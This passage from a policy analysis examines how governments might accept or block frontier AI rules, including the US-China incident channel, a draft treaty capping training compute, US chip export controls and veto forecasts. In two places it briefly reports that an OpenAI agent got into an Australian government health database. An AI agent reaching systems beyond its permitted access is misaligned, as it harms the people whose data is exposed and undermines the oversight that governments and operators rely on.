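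These counts are uncertain because they cover only 17 of the 194 governments that spoke in the Assembly, and journalists picked most of the quotations, probably favouring sharp ones. They also leave out any government that disliked the idea of frontier rules but kept quiet. Some of the coding is a matter of judgement. Jaishankar's "right of each nation" and Nigeria's refusal to surrender to "paranoia" could both count as refusal of constraint, which would make the main count five for refusal and two for development rights.

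A more basic limit is that the speakers were not responding to any particular text. They may not have mentioned burden because nobody had named a fee or a duty. A draft treaty capping training compute could turn India's general claim into a firm objection. Speakers' stated reasons may also hide their governments' wish to avoid constraints, though Kratsios hardly concealed his government's.

### The US–China channel and the months that followed

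Within days of Kratsios's speech, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The agreement came at the end of a three-day summit in Washington between Trump and President Xi Jinping, which otherwise produced no major breakthrough.

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' almost identical descriptions of their talks. The White House called them a dialogue on "super intelligence", because Trump dislikes the term AI, while China's State Council kept the usual term. Both governments spoke of exchanging views on risks and benefits, and neither mentioned inspections or limits on development.

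On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US-China AI dialogue had been launched. He wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly of a serious incident involving its own models. Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described the talks as still to come. The governments had not said publicly what would trigger an alert, who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

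Even so, the channel shows that the American refusal has limits. Washington will accept a reciprocal arrangement with its main rival if no international body runs it and no other country has a say. The two states, which host most of the frontier developers, also needed nobody else's consent to set it up. In a consensus body, any delegation could have delayed the channel while bargaining for something else.

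The drawback for other countries is that a warning might go only to Washington and Beijing. Bengio and Altman had asked for shared reporting, and the signatories of the Call for Control also wanted it. In September, according to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a government database of health statistics. The published terms would not entitle Australia to a warning about such a case. The arrangement therefore gives new grounds for the complaint that other countries lack a voice, although a country loses less by being left out of a hotline than by having its own AI development capped.

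The General Assembly's work on AI has so far mainly produced statements of principle and forums for discussion. It adopted its first resolutions on AI in 2024, and the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue followed. States can accept these more easily than a duty on developers, because they can take part without changing what their companies do.

At another Security Council debate on 24 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking governments to agree on "common baselines for frontier AI systems", common ways to evaluate and verify risks, and a multilateral framework with independent oversight (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). He also wanted AI companies to be accountable, as makers of aircraft and medicines are.

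At the same debate, Fu defended "the legitimate rights of all countries to use technology for peaceful purposes" and opposed technological barriers and an overly broad idea of national security (Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026)). The wording is close to Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Brazil and Egypt cited against the fuel proposals. A right to peaceful use is compatible with testing and incident reports, but a government could also cite it to resist limits on chips or training runs.

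## Limits on computing power and access to chips

Researchers have drafted a detailed treaty that would cap training runs everywhere, and the United States has written detailed export rules that decide which countries can buy advanced chips. No government had to respond to a proposal of either kind at the 2026 UN meetings. Both the treaty and the export rules would affect countries with no frontier developer, because universities, companies and government laboratories there use the same chips.

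### The draft treaty on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. It starts from the argument of a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. The agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing AI.

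The draft would ban training new models with more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would need approval in advance and could use only techniques on an approved list. By mid-2025, companies had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap. Further training of those models would be limited to 10^23 operations.

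A cap on computing power weakens over time because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed falls by a factor of three each year. The draft therefore also bans research into better general-purpose training methods and more efficient AI chips.

Inspectors must know where the chips are to enforce the cap. The draft covers any cluster of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, which were introduced in 2022. Governments would have 120 days to find every such cluster, bring it into a declared facility and register its location and the chips' serial numbers. Owners would need permission to move a chip. Inspectors would monitor each site continuously, and if they could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

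If research continued, the smallest cluster that inspectors needed to watch would also shrink threefold a year, from 16 chips to about five after one year and less than one after three. The rule would then cover home computers, which is the main reason given for restricting research.

### Who owns more than sixteen chips

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fill two standard servers. One reason given for the 16-chip limit is that few individuals own that much equipment. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24.

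Institutions would cross the limit more easily because the draft counts all the chips on one site together, even if different departments own them. It also limits memory separately from speed. One version of the A100, Nvidia's 2020 chip, has as much memory as an H100 but is about a third as fast. Seventeen of those would exceed the memory limit, although together they are only as fast as about five H100s.

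The table applies the limit to four invented owners in a middle-income country and to two real supercomputers, in Thailand and Brazil.

| Owner | Equipment | Speed in H100s | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital with one research server | 8 A100s | 2.5 | No |
| University laboratory | 16 H100s | 16 | No, exactly at the limit |
| Three university departments in one building | 24 A100s | 7.6 | Yes, because of memory |
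| Software company with one recent server | 8 B200s | 18 | Yes |
| Thailand's national supercomputer, LANTA | 704 A100s | 222 | Yes |
| Petrobras, Brazil's state oil company (Pégaso) | About 2,000 A100s | About 630 | Yes |

Most hospitals would probably fall below the threshold unless they shared a site with a medical school or bought a large new server. The threshold would often cover university computing centres, big industrial companies and local AI firms. A limit that sounds high for a person would therefore apply to many institutions, even in a country that will never train a frontier model.

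Under the draft, owners of clusters smaller than 1,000 H100s would keep ownership of their chips but house them in a limited number of shared, monitored facilities and log in remotely. The draft treats this as a modest demand because many organisations already rent computing power this way. It would be a bigger change for a hospital that keeps patient scans on its own machines. But inspecting small clusters on site would be expensive. At the IAEA's rough average of €57,000 per field check, a single visit to a sixteen-chip cluster would cost more than a tenth of the price of the chips.

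The members of the agreement's governing council would pay its regular budget, so a state without developers would owe no dues. It would still have to locate chip clusters, pass laws with penalties, and set up an agency to track AI researchers. The research ban might affect its universities more than the inspections would, since laboratories with few chips have the most reason to study training methods that need less computing power.

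### A council of two

The cap would treat states more equally than the Non-Proliferation Treaty does, because it would bind the United States and China as tightly as it would Thailand. Control of the system would be much less equal. The governing council would start with only two members, the United States and China, each with a veto, but could admit others.

The United States and China would have several privileges. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve in writing every training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, wherever it took place. A short-notice "challenge" inspection of a suspected site would also need both countries' consent, so each could block an inspection on its own territory, which no other state could do. Amendments would bind every party once the two countries agreed. Reagan objected to a similar arrangement in the seabed treaty.

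The draft also allows lighter monitoring of sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence data centres. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this could damage the agreement if governments thought it unfair. Most facilities with a good claim to the exception would belong to the major powers.

A state could not avoid the rule by refusing to sign. Parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders, and would need authorisation to sell them other modern chips, including phone processors. Any party with credible evidence that a state was trying to build superintelligence could respond with sabotage, seizure or, as a last resort, air strikes. A party that withdrew would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. A government that disliked the draft would therefore need to block it before adoption.

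*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, has the same limits on training and chips but a less lopsided structure. Its 15-member council would consist of the UN Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected states. A majority could order a challenge inspection, so no member could veto one on its own soil. Every party would pay dues on a scale derived from the UN's, and any party could block an amendment.

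The limits on training and chips therefore do not require rule by two states. Scher and colleagues prefer a small council because fewer governments would have to agree before the rules could change. That is a reasonable concern in a fast-moving field, but a majority could adjust the thresholds even in the wider version of the council. A two-member council would save time mainly on larger changes, and other governments would lose status under it.

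### Benefits and the nuclear model

The proposal is meant to attract states with access to AI and chips as well as safety. Parties could keep using existing AI systems and could normally buy chips from each other. They could also develop specialised AI for medicine, science or self-driving cars, with exemptions from the cap where officials judged the work safe. Under the proposal, security and access to AI infrastructure could encourage reluctant states to join, and sanctions could follow if these were not enough.

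Parts of the proposed agreement are modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The preamble pairs a grave danger with a promise to preserve the benefits. The ban on selling chips to countries outside the agreement has a precedent in Article III of the treaty, and a conference would review the agreement every three years. The agreement is meant to be stronger than the treaty, because India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired the bomb outside it, and on the premise that even one superintelligence would be too many.

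The draft borrows less from the part of the nuclear bargain that developing countries value most. It has no "inalienable right" to develop the technology, no duty to share it and no fund. A sketch of earlier stages mentions pooled resources that would spare countries the cost of independent programmes, but it does not specify who would contribute. The chip rule lets parties keep access to chips that outsiders lose, whereas the ozone fund gave India and China new money.

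The cap would also preserve the advantage of companies that have already trained larger models. The largest models on Epoch AI's list used more than 10^26 operations, over a hundred times the cap. Their owners could go on selling them, and the draft gives other parties no access to models they did not train. A Thai company could not build a comparable model while the cap lasted. The nuclear treaty similarly recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a device before 1967. AI differs in that many developers have published their models' weights, which any country can download.

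On the other hand, the cap would stop the leaders from getting further ahead. A country with no prospect of catching up might prefer a fixed gap to a growing one. The development-rights objection is therefore stronger for India, which wants its own models, than for a country that expects to buy AI from others with or without the cap.

The draft concentrates on training because existing models at the time did not seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. It warns that governments would need more invasive controls on how people use AI if they waited until models could do so. Models have become much more capable since the draft was written, and a version written now would probably have to monitor ordinary use more closely.

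### Chips for certified states

Another proposal copies the nuclear supply rules more directly, without a cap on training. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests an International AI Agency to set safety standards and check that governments enforce them. A "Secure Chips Agreement" would forbid its members to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state the agency had not found compliant.

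The plan depends on the few places that dominate the supply chain, which Belfield lists as the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Registering and tracking advanced chips could begin with reports from six companies. Data-centre AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 chips, so nearly all other chip trade would continue as before. Buyers could not avoid the rule for long by stockpiling, because chips become outdated within a few years.

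Belfield concedes that critics could call the agreement arrogant and an "unfair divide," as they have the nuclear treaty. Large chip importers without an effective frontier law, such as the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia, might resent it. Belfield answers that American export controls already divide the world and will probably continue, whereas this agreement would give an excluded state a way back in.

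That answer is partly convincing, because a state could pass the test by changing its conduct, whereas no country can now meet the 1967 cutoff for nuclear-weapon status. The test also resembles the condition that nuclear suppliers adopted in 2011, which Argentina and Brazil could meet through their joint inspections. But a country that only wanted to run AI services at scale would need a frontier regulator to qualify, even if none of its companies trained frontier models. Belfield also thinks the agency would more likely start among American allies without China, so most of the states it judged would have had no part in writing the standards.

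### How long a cap would last

How long a limit lasts affects how much future development a state expects to lose. The superintelligence draft has no end date. It suggests lifting the restrictions once researchers have a record of solving safety problems and governments have controls on misuse, but the two council members would decide.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed on a cap and are pressing others to join. The proposed cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events.

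The notice period is based on a scenario in which an outsider suddenly acquires enough chips to compete. The fastest any frontier data centre has been built is about four months, so signatories could respond before the outsider got ahead. Finke also reviewed eight arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none specified conditions for ending the whole treaty.

A near-capable state would find a five-year limit much easier to accept than an indefinite one. A fixed end date also changes who benefits from deadlock. One holdout on the council could keep the cap in place if it continued by default, as happened with the sanctions on Iraq, but could end it if it expired by default. An expiry date would give other states a chance to bargain, as the end of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's first term did in 1995.

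Finke's version has a safety drawback, because developers who expected the cap to expire could spend the last year preparing to race. States convinced of the danger would want a longer term than states worried about their own development.

### The American ranking of January 2025

In the last week of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, that required licences for advanced chips worldwide. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), the rule also controlled exports of the weights of closed models.

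The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The first held the United States and 18 close partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, whose companies could buy chips almost freely. The second held about 120 countries, each of which could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027. An agreement with Washington could double that number. The third held China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes, which could buy essentially no chips.

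Buyers in the middle tier could order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without the orders counting against the national cap. Companies that met strict security rules could apply for "validated end user" status, which let them buy more and came in single-country and worldwide versions, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

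At 2025 prices, 1,700 H100s cost about $53 million. The hospital, the university departments and both supercomputers in the earlier table would have fallen below that threshold. The 50,000 chips allowed under the national cap cost about $1.6 billion. A country that used all of them to train one model could have reached 10^26 operations in about 23 days, under the superintelligence draft treaty's assumptions about chip speed. In 2025, the rule therefore let a middle-tier country train a model with a hundred times as many operations as the draft treaty would allow anyone. The cap would have become more restrictive as frontier models grew.

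Even so, the rule drew more open protest than any other frontier AI rule discussed so far. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions objections from industry and American partners and allies. The ranking put 17 of the EU's 27 members in the middle tier, including Poland, Portugal and the Baltic states, and also divided NATO members between tiers. The European Commission immediately expressed concern about the limits on selected members and said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Nvidia also opposed the rule.

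On 13 May 2025, two days before most exporters had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would have burdened companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". By this account, foreign governments objected to their status under the rule. Commercial pressure probably mattered too, since capping customers' purchases would also have limited Nvidia's sales.

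The cap had not yet affected any middle-tier country, so present losses cannot explain the protests. Some of the protests were about future development, because several governments were planning large data centres. But Poland and Germany belonged to the same single market and alliance, and the rule explicitly treated them differently. A Polish government could resent the unequal treatment even if it never needed 50,000 chips.

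### Licences for overseas data centres

Dropping the rule caused confusion about which older controls still applied. Quartz (2026) reports that the question was whether Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy advanced chips without the required licences. BIS (2026) said in guidance dated 31 May 2026 that companies headquartered in China had needed licences all along, wherever they operated. Washington had meanwhile loosened its controls on direct sales to China. From January 2026 it would consider exports of some chips, such as the H200, case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

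Renting left another gap, since a company can use a chip over the internet without importing it. A rule to close this gap took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies more than about 758 H100s' worth of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or an embargoed country. The exact limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure in American export law. Data centres already above that level have 90 days to get a licence for the service.

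A data centre in Malaysia can still rent 700 H100s to a Chinese customer. At the draft treaty's assumed speeds, 758 H100s would need about two weeks to reach 10^24 operations and more than four years to reach 10^26. The threshold exempts ordinary customers but covers those that could train near the frontier. Linked data centres are counted together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold simply by dividing its chips among buildings.

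The second part of the rule also ranks countries by name. Advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence, because BIS considers these countries a diversion risk. Morrison Foerster notes an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States, who need only be covered by the exporter's reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in São Paulo more easily than Petrobras can, and a Brazilian hospital could need a US licence for a single server.

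The same rule formally removed most of the January 2025 rule. The new list is much shorter and has no national caps, so fewer governments have a grievance. Those that do can say Washington singled them out, and Brazil has objected to unequal technology rules for decades. These governments can comment until 19 January 2027, but they have no vote.

### What each rule costs a state without developers

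The table compares the effects on a middle-income state such as Thailand. The superintelligence draft would cover Thailand, the 2025 rule put it in the middle tier, and the 2026 rule names it.

| | Draft treaty | January 2025 rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present cost (c) | Registration, moving and inspection of clusters worth about $500,000 or more | Almost none below 1,700 H100s a year | Licences and delays for buyers without an American parent |
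| Future development (f) | No large model while the cap lasts | A national ceiling of about 50,000 H100s through 2027 | Depends on American licensing decisions |
| Status (d) | Equal cap, unequal council | Below 18 named partners | Named as a diversion risk |

A limit on the quantity of computing power is easier to defend as fair than a ranking of countries by name, but it affects more ordinary institutions. A ranking can leave universities alone and still offend their governments. The draft treaty would do some of both, because its cap applies to everyone and its council has two named members.

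### The security case for each

The argument for the draft treaty is that a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the limit elsewhere, another country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. On that view, a limit that exempted developing countries would only move the danger, so it must cover Thailand even though Thailand is not causing the problem.

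If the premise is right, the safety benefit (b in the blocking condition) is as large for Thailand as for the United States, but the premise is disputed. The paper cites many experts who put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, and acknowledges that estimates differ. It also concedes that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI and would create some risk of authoritarian abuse.

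The American rules have a narrower purpose. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the January 2025 rule aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries that accepted security conditions. BIS (2026) says in its press release on the November rule that data centres in third countries must not be used to get around the limits on physical exports. The concern is credible. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and renting a chip provides the same computing power as smuggling one.

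Most of that benefit goes to the United States and the allies that share its fears about China. Thailand gains little safety from stopping a Chinese company from renting chips in Bangkok, and it loses the rental income. Its government might still cooperate to keep American investment, but that investment would be a side payment (s), not a reason to think the rule is fair.

Suppose a government counts a global AI catastrophe as a loss of 100 and believes the draft treaty would prevent it. Accepting the treaty would lose it 2 now, 5 in future development and 4 in status, while blocking it would lose it 1. The government would accept the treaty if it put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, and would object at 2 per cent. If a broader council cut the loss of status from 4 to 1, it would accept at 7 per cent. These numbers are invented, but in this example a government's estimate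 of the danger could matter more to its decision than either the inspections or the council.

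## Which AI rules would draw vetoes, and from whom

Thailand's choice in that example depends on invented numbers. Real negotiations give better evidence of which governments object to a rule and which of them then block it.

| Case | Who paid | Who objected | Stated ground | Did anyone block? | What ended the objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Non-nuclear states, which gave up the bomb and accepted inspection | India and others | Discrimination | No; India stayed out | Nothing for India; most others joined over decades |
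| Additional Protocol, 1997 | States with nuclear industries | Brazil, Argentina, Egypt | Slow disarmament, existing inspections, Israel | No; signing is voluntary | Nothing so far |
| Fuel-supply limits, 2004–2010 | Nobody at once | Brazil, Argentina, Egypt, South Africa, Canada | Right to peaceful technology, trade | Developing states on the IAEA board stalled them in 2009 | Dropping the limits turned opposition into abstention |
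| Treaty review conferences, 1975–2026 | Nobody; the texts were declarations | Nuclear and non-nuclear states | Disarmament, the Middle East, wars | Yes, six of eleven failed | Usually nothing |
| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | States that might still test | India | Discrimination, no disarmament timetable | Yes, India | Nothing |
| Fissile material talks | States still making bomb material | Pakistan | Unequal stocks, India's trade exemption | Yes, Pakistan | Nothing; nobody offered equal terms |
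| Deep seabed mining, 1982 | Mining companies and rich governments | United States, Britain, West Germany | Control, forced technology sales, future access | No; they stayed out | The 1994 cuts, except in the US Senate |
| Ozone, 1987 | CFC makers and users, mostly in rich countries | India, China | Rich countries caused the damage | No; they stayed out | A fund, an equal say and trade limits |
| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | Public bodies that use AI | United States and allies; EU governments | Congress undecided; security is a national matter | No; some threatened not to sign | Exemptions and a choice of duties |
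| US chip ranking, 2025 | Buyers in middle-tier countries, later on | European Commission, Nvidia | Unequal treatment, lost trade | Nobody had a vote | The United States withdrew it |
| Autonomous weapons talks, 2026 | Armed forces that build them | Russia, United States | Russia rejected the word "negotiate" | Yes, Russia | A weaker mandate |

Governments in these cases objected to losing a future option, to outside control of something they already had, to paying for other people's benefit, or to ranking below somebody else. None objected mainly to the cost of administering a rule. Governments complained of discrimination in at least six of the eleven cases, but most of those that complained blocked nothing. India and Pakistan each blocked a binding rule, but both had weapons programmes to protect.

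New terms usually settled objections over commercial stakes, as with seabed mining, CFCs and chips. Nothing settled the objections of governments that feared a rival's weapons, although negotiators seldom offered them what they had asked for.

All four cases in which one or a few states cast an outright veto come from arms negotiations that ran on consensus, so we can't tell from them whether the subject or the voting rule did more to produce the vetoes. India and China might have blocked the Montreal Protocol if they had been able to.

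### A forecast for eight types of rule

Suppose that in 2027 sponsors put a binding text of each type to a body that is open to every UN member and decides by consensus. That is a harder test than most UN bodies would set. Even the General Assembly's Second Committee, which by custom avoids votes, took recorded votes on 12 of the 13 texts it approved in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

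The first table gives the costs of each rule and the likely form of dilution.

| Rule | Who pays now | Who might pay later | Likely dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing and transparency | Frontier developers and host states | Developers elsewhere, if the threshold is fixed | Voluntary standards; each state tests its own companies |
| Incident reporting | Frontier developers and host states | Companies that build on their models | A channel between two states, summaries for the rest |
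| Data-centre inspection | Mainly the United States and China | India, Malaysia and Gulf states as they build | Exempt military sites; visits only with consent |
| Caps on compute or capability | The leading developers | India, France, Gulf states | A high cap and a short term |
| Limits on chip transfers | Chip makers and foreign buyers | Any country planning large data centres | Exemptions for favoured buyers |
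| Licences reserved to listed states or firms | Nobody, until an unlisted firm wants to train | Every later entrant | Open criteria in place of the list |
| Benefit-sharing duties | Rich governments and their developers | China, if others class it as a donor | A voluntary fund |
| Ban on AI-aided biological weapons | Almost nobody | AI and biotechnology companies, if inspectors come | No inspection |

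The second table lists the most likely blocker and the chance that it would block. The last column gives the chance that a state without a leading developer would still block the text if the United States and China had already agreed on it, as the United States and the Soviet Union had in 1968. The percentages are rough judgements and exclude governments that might block over an unrelated dispute, as Russia did over Ukraine in 2022.

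| Rule | Likeliest blocker | Its ground | Chance it blocks | Chance others block if the US and China agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing and transparency | United States | No global authority over AI | 85% | 15% |
| Incident reporting | United States | Security secrets | 60% | 5% |
| Data-centre inspection | United States or China | Sovereignty, military secrets | 95% | 30% |
| Caps on compute or capability | United States | No reason to pause | 95% | 60% |
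| Limits on chip transfers | China | Right to peaceful technology | 90% | 80% |
| Reserved licences | India | Discrimination | 90% | 90% |
| Benefit-sharing duties | United States | Property rights, unfair treatment of its companies | 90% | 5% |
| Ban on AI-aided biological weapons | Russia | National control | 15% | 5% |

The forecasts are best supported where a government has already refused something similar, as with caps and inspection. They are least supported for incident reporting and the biological weapons ban, because no government has yet had to respond to a binding text on either. Five of the eight forecasts depend on the current American position, which another president could change.

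### Duties on developers

If the United States and China accepted mandatory testing, few other governments would have a reason to block it. Argentina under Milei is the most likely exception. China's ambassador told the Security Council in September that technology companies should submit to public regulation and oversight, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). China could therefore probably accept tests by its own officials, but it would find foreign evaluators much harder to accept.

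Testing could burden developers in poorer countries if each market required its own certificate. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) recommends common evaluation methods so that a company can show compliance once and use the result everywhere. A rule setting these methods could save small developers money.

Incident reporting has a precedent in the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which governments negotiated after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 and which was in force by the end of October. It requires a state to warn others when a release of radiation might cross borders, but reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. A treaty on reporting AI incidents could pass the same way, by leaving out military systems.

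AI incidents are harder to share because a report may describe a weakness that others can exploit. A Microsoft executive told the Security Council in November that attackers now typically need less than 24 hours to turn a newly found weakness into a working attack, EconoTimes reports. Host states would hesitate to send such details to 190 governments. Experts in Lim and Kok (2026), *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, see room for the two countries to cooperate on shared cybersecurity weaknesses, but mistrust and commercial rivalry limit even that channel.

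Other states have a strong claim to some information about incidents. The News International reported that Australia learned only months later that an OpenAI agent had got into a government system. A workable compromise might be to warn every government promptly when an incident affects it, and share the technical details only with those who can fix the fault.

The United States or China would probably be the first to veto data-centre inspections, because the same buildings can serve companies and armed forces. Whether other states would object depends on the minimum cluster size subject to inspection. If inspectors visited only sites large enough to train a frontier model, most countries would have no sites to inspect. Under the 16-chip limit in the draft superintelligence treaty, universities and oil companies would also have to admit inspectors.

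### Limits that could preserve a lead

States without leading developers would be most likely to veto caps, chip limits and reserved licences, because each could leave them permanently behind. Some of these rules favour the leading states more openly than others. A cap sets the same limit for everyone but preserves the lead of whoever trained a larger model first. A chip limit divides states that buy chips from those that sell them. A reserved licence divides states by name, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does, which is why it has the highest figure in the last column.

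Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Yoshua Bengio asked the Security Council for licensing of frontier AI. Licensing doesn't have to be exclusive. A licence that any company could earn by passing safety tests would raise the same few objections as a testing duty. But if only today's leaders could afford the tests, India would have a fair complaint even without a list.

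States that make chips would have little reason to propose a limit on chip transfers in a consensus body, where China could block it. They can impose export controls themselves, as the United States did again in November. Buyers then lose access to chips and have no veto over the decision. Their best remaining leverage is commercial, which the European Union used successfully in 2025 with help from Nvidia.

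### Benefit-sharing duties

A benefit-sharing duty would oblige developers or their host states to share money, technology or access to models. Poorer countries might want one for its own sake or in return for accepting a safety rule. So far governments have agreed on this aim only in non-binding terms. In 2024 the General Assembly, with American support, adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on wider access to AI, according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support to Equalize Global AI*.

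That agreement had weakened by November 2026, when Russia brought the Second Committee a draft on AI and development. The draft would affirm the UN's role in discussing civilian AI and support the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. EconoTimes reports a vote of 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, while Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) reports 42 abstentions. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

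The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said it would prejudge a separate UN process on digital policy. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Russia's deputy ambassador told the state outlet Sputnik that the real resistance concerned technology sharing and development aid.

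The vote is weak evidence about benefit-sharing, because many European governments had reasons to oppose anything Russia introduced. Still, it shows how the politics change when the subject moves from safety to development. Norway, which had launched the Call for Control with Finland two months earlier, voted against. Under a consensus rule, 57 governments could have blocked a text that created no duty to share anything.

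A binding duty to share AI would do worse. The American government's policy is already to spread AI by selling it. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* describes an executive order whose stated objective is worldwide adoption of American technologies, standards and governance models. Under a treaty right to that technology, countries that now buy it could demand it instead, and the United States would lose the influence that comes with selling it. China says AI should be "a shared asset for all humanity" and releases many open models, but it has not offered to make its companies share their best ones.

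### Narrow bans

Anthropic's Dario Amodei is probably right that every state could support a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its parties to develop such weapons by any method, so they would give up little by accepting a ban on doing it with AI.

The difficulty is checking compliance. The 1972 convention has no inspectors, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have created them, saying it would endanger national security and companies' confidential information. American policy may have shifted. President Trump told the General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. If the new ban included inspections, the chance of a veto from Russia or the United States would rise from 15 per cent to perhaps 60 per cent.

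A ban could also become expensive if it required developers to stop their models from helping with biological weapons. A company can add safeguards to a model that runs on its own computers, but users can remove safeguards from an open-weight model. The requirement could therefore hurt Chinese developers and the many countries that rely on their open-weight models.

A narrow subject doesn't guarantee agreement. The autonomous weapons talks also concerned one use of AI, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of November's conference and blocked the word "negotiate" on the last (Løvold). Several armed forces want autonomous weapons, while no government openly wants biological ones. Red Lines, a campaign for bans on unacceptable uses of AI, asked governments to reach an agreement with robust enforcement by the end of 2026, but they had not done so by early December.

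### Two rules through the blocking condition

A state blocks a rule when c + f + d − b − s > k, as stated at the start. The table applies this condition to a cap, as judged by a near-capable state, and to a benefit-sharing duty, as judged by a host state. The numbers are again invented, and both governments are willing to bargain.

| Rule and design | c | f | d | b | s | k | c + f + d − b − s | Result |
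|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indefinite cap | 0 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 6 | Blocks |
| Cap that ends after five years | 0 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 | Blocks |
| Indefinite cap, vote on the council | 0 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 | Blocks |
| Five-year cap, vote on the council | 0 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Accepts |
| Duty to supply technology on request | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 10 | Blocks |
| Contribution to a fund of fixed size | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Accepts |

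The near-capable state loses nothing today, but an indefinite cap takes away future gains it values at 8. Limiting the cap to five years halves that loss but slightly lowers the safety benefit, since developers might race once the cap ends. Giving the state a vote on the council halves its loss of status. The state joins only if it gets both changes.

That result depends on the state believing in the danger. If it valued the five-year cap at 3, the total would be 3 and it would block again, even with its vote on the council.

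The host state's figures are based on the seabed and ozone cases. A duty to supply technology on request costs the host state's companies sales now and helps their future competitors, and nobody can predict the total cost. A fixed contribution to a fund would avoid the loss to competitors and limit the other costs. The current American government would still refuse, because it objects to the authority that would run the fund.

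### Designs that might remove an objection

Thresholds that move with the technology work best for testing duties, because a latecomer stays outside the rule until it comes close to the leaders. They do less to make a cap acceptable. The seabed treaty's limit on nickel production rose automatically with world consumption, but industrial countries still insisted on removing it because they cared about how much production the formula allowed. India would likewise judge a rising compute cap by how much compute it allowed.

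Criteria are better than a list of named states only if a state that fails them today can meet them later by its own efforts, as with the nuclear suppliers' inspection condition. A licence open only to "companies that have already trained a model above 10^26 operations" would be as closed to newcomers as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 cutoff for nuclear-weapon states, even if it sounded neutral.

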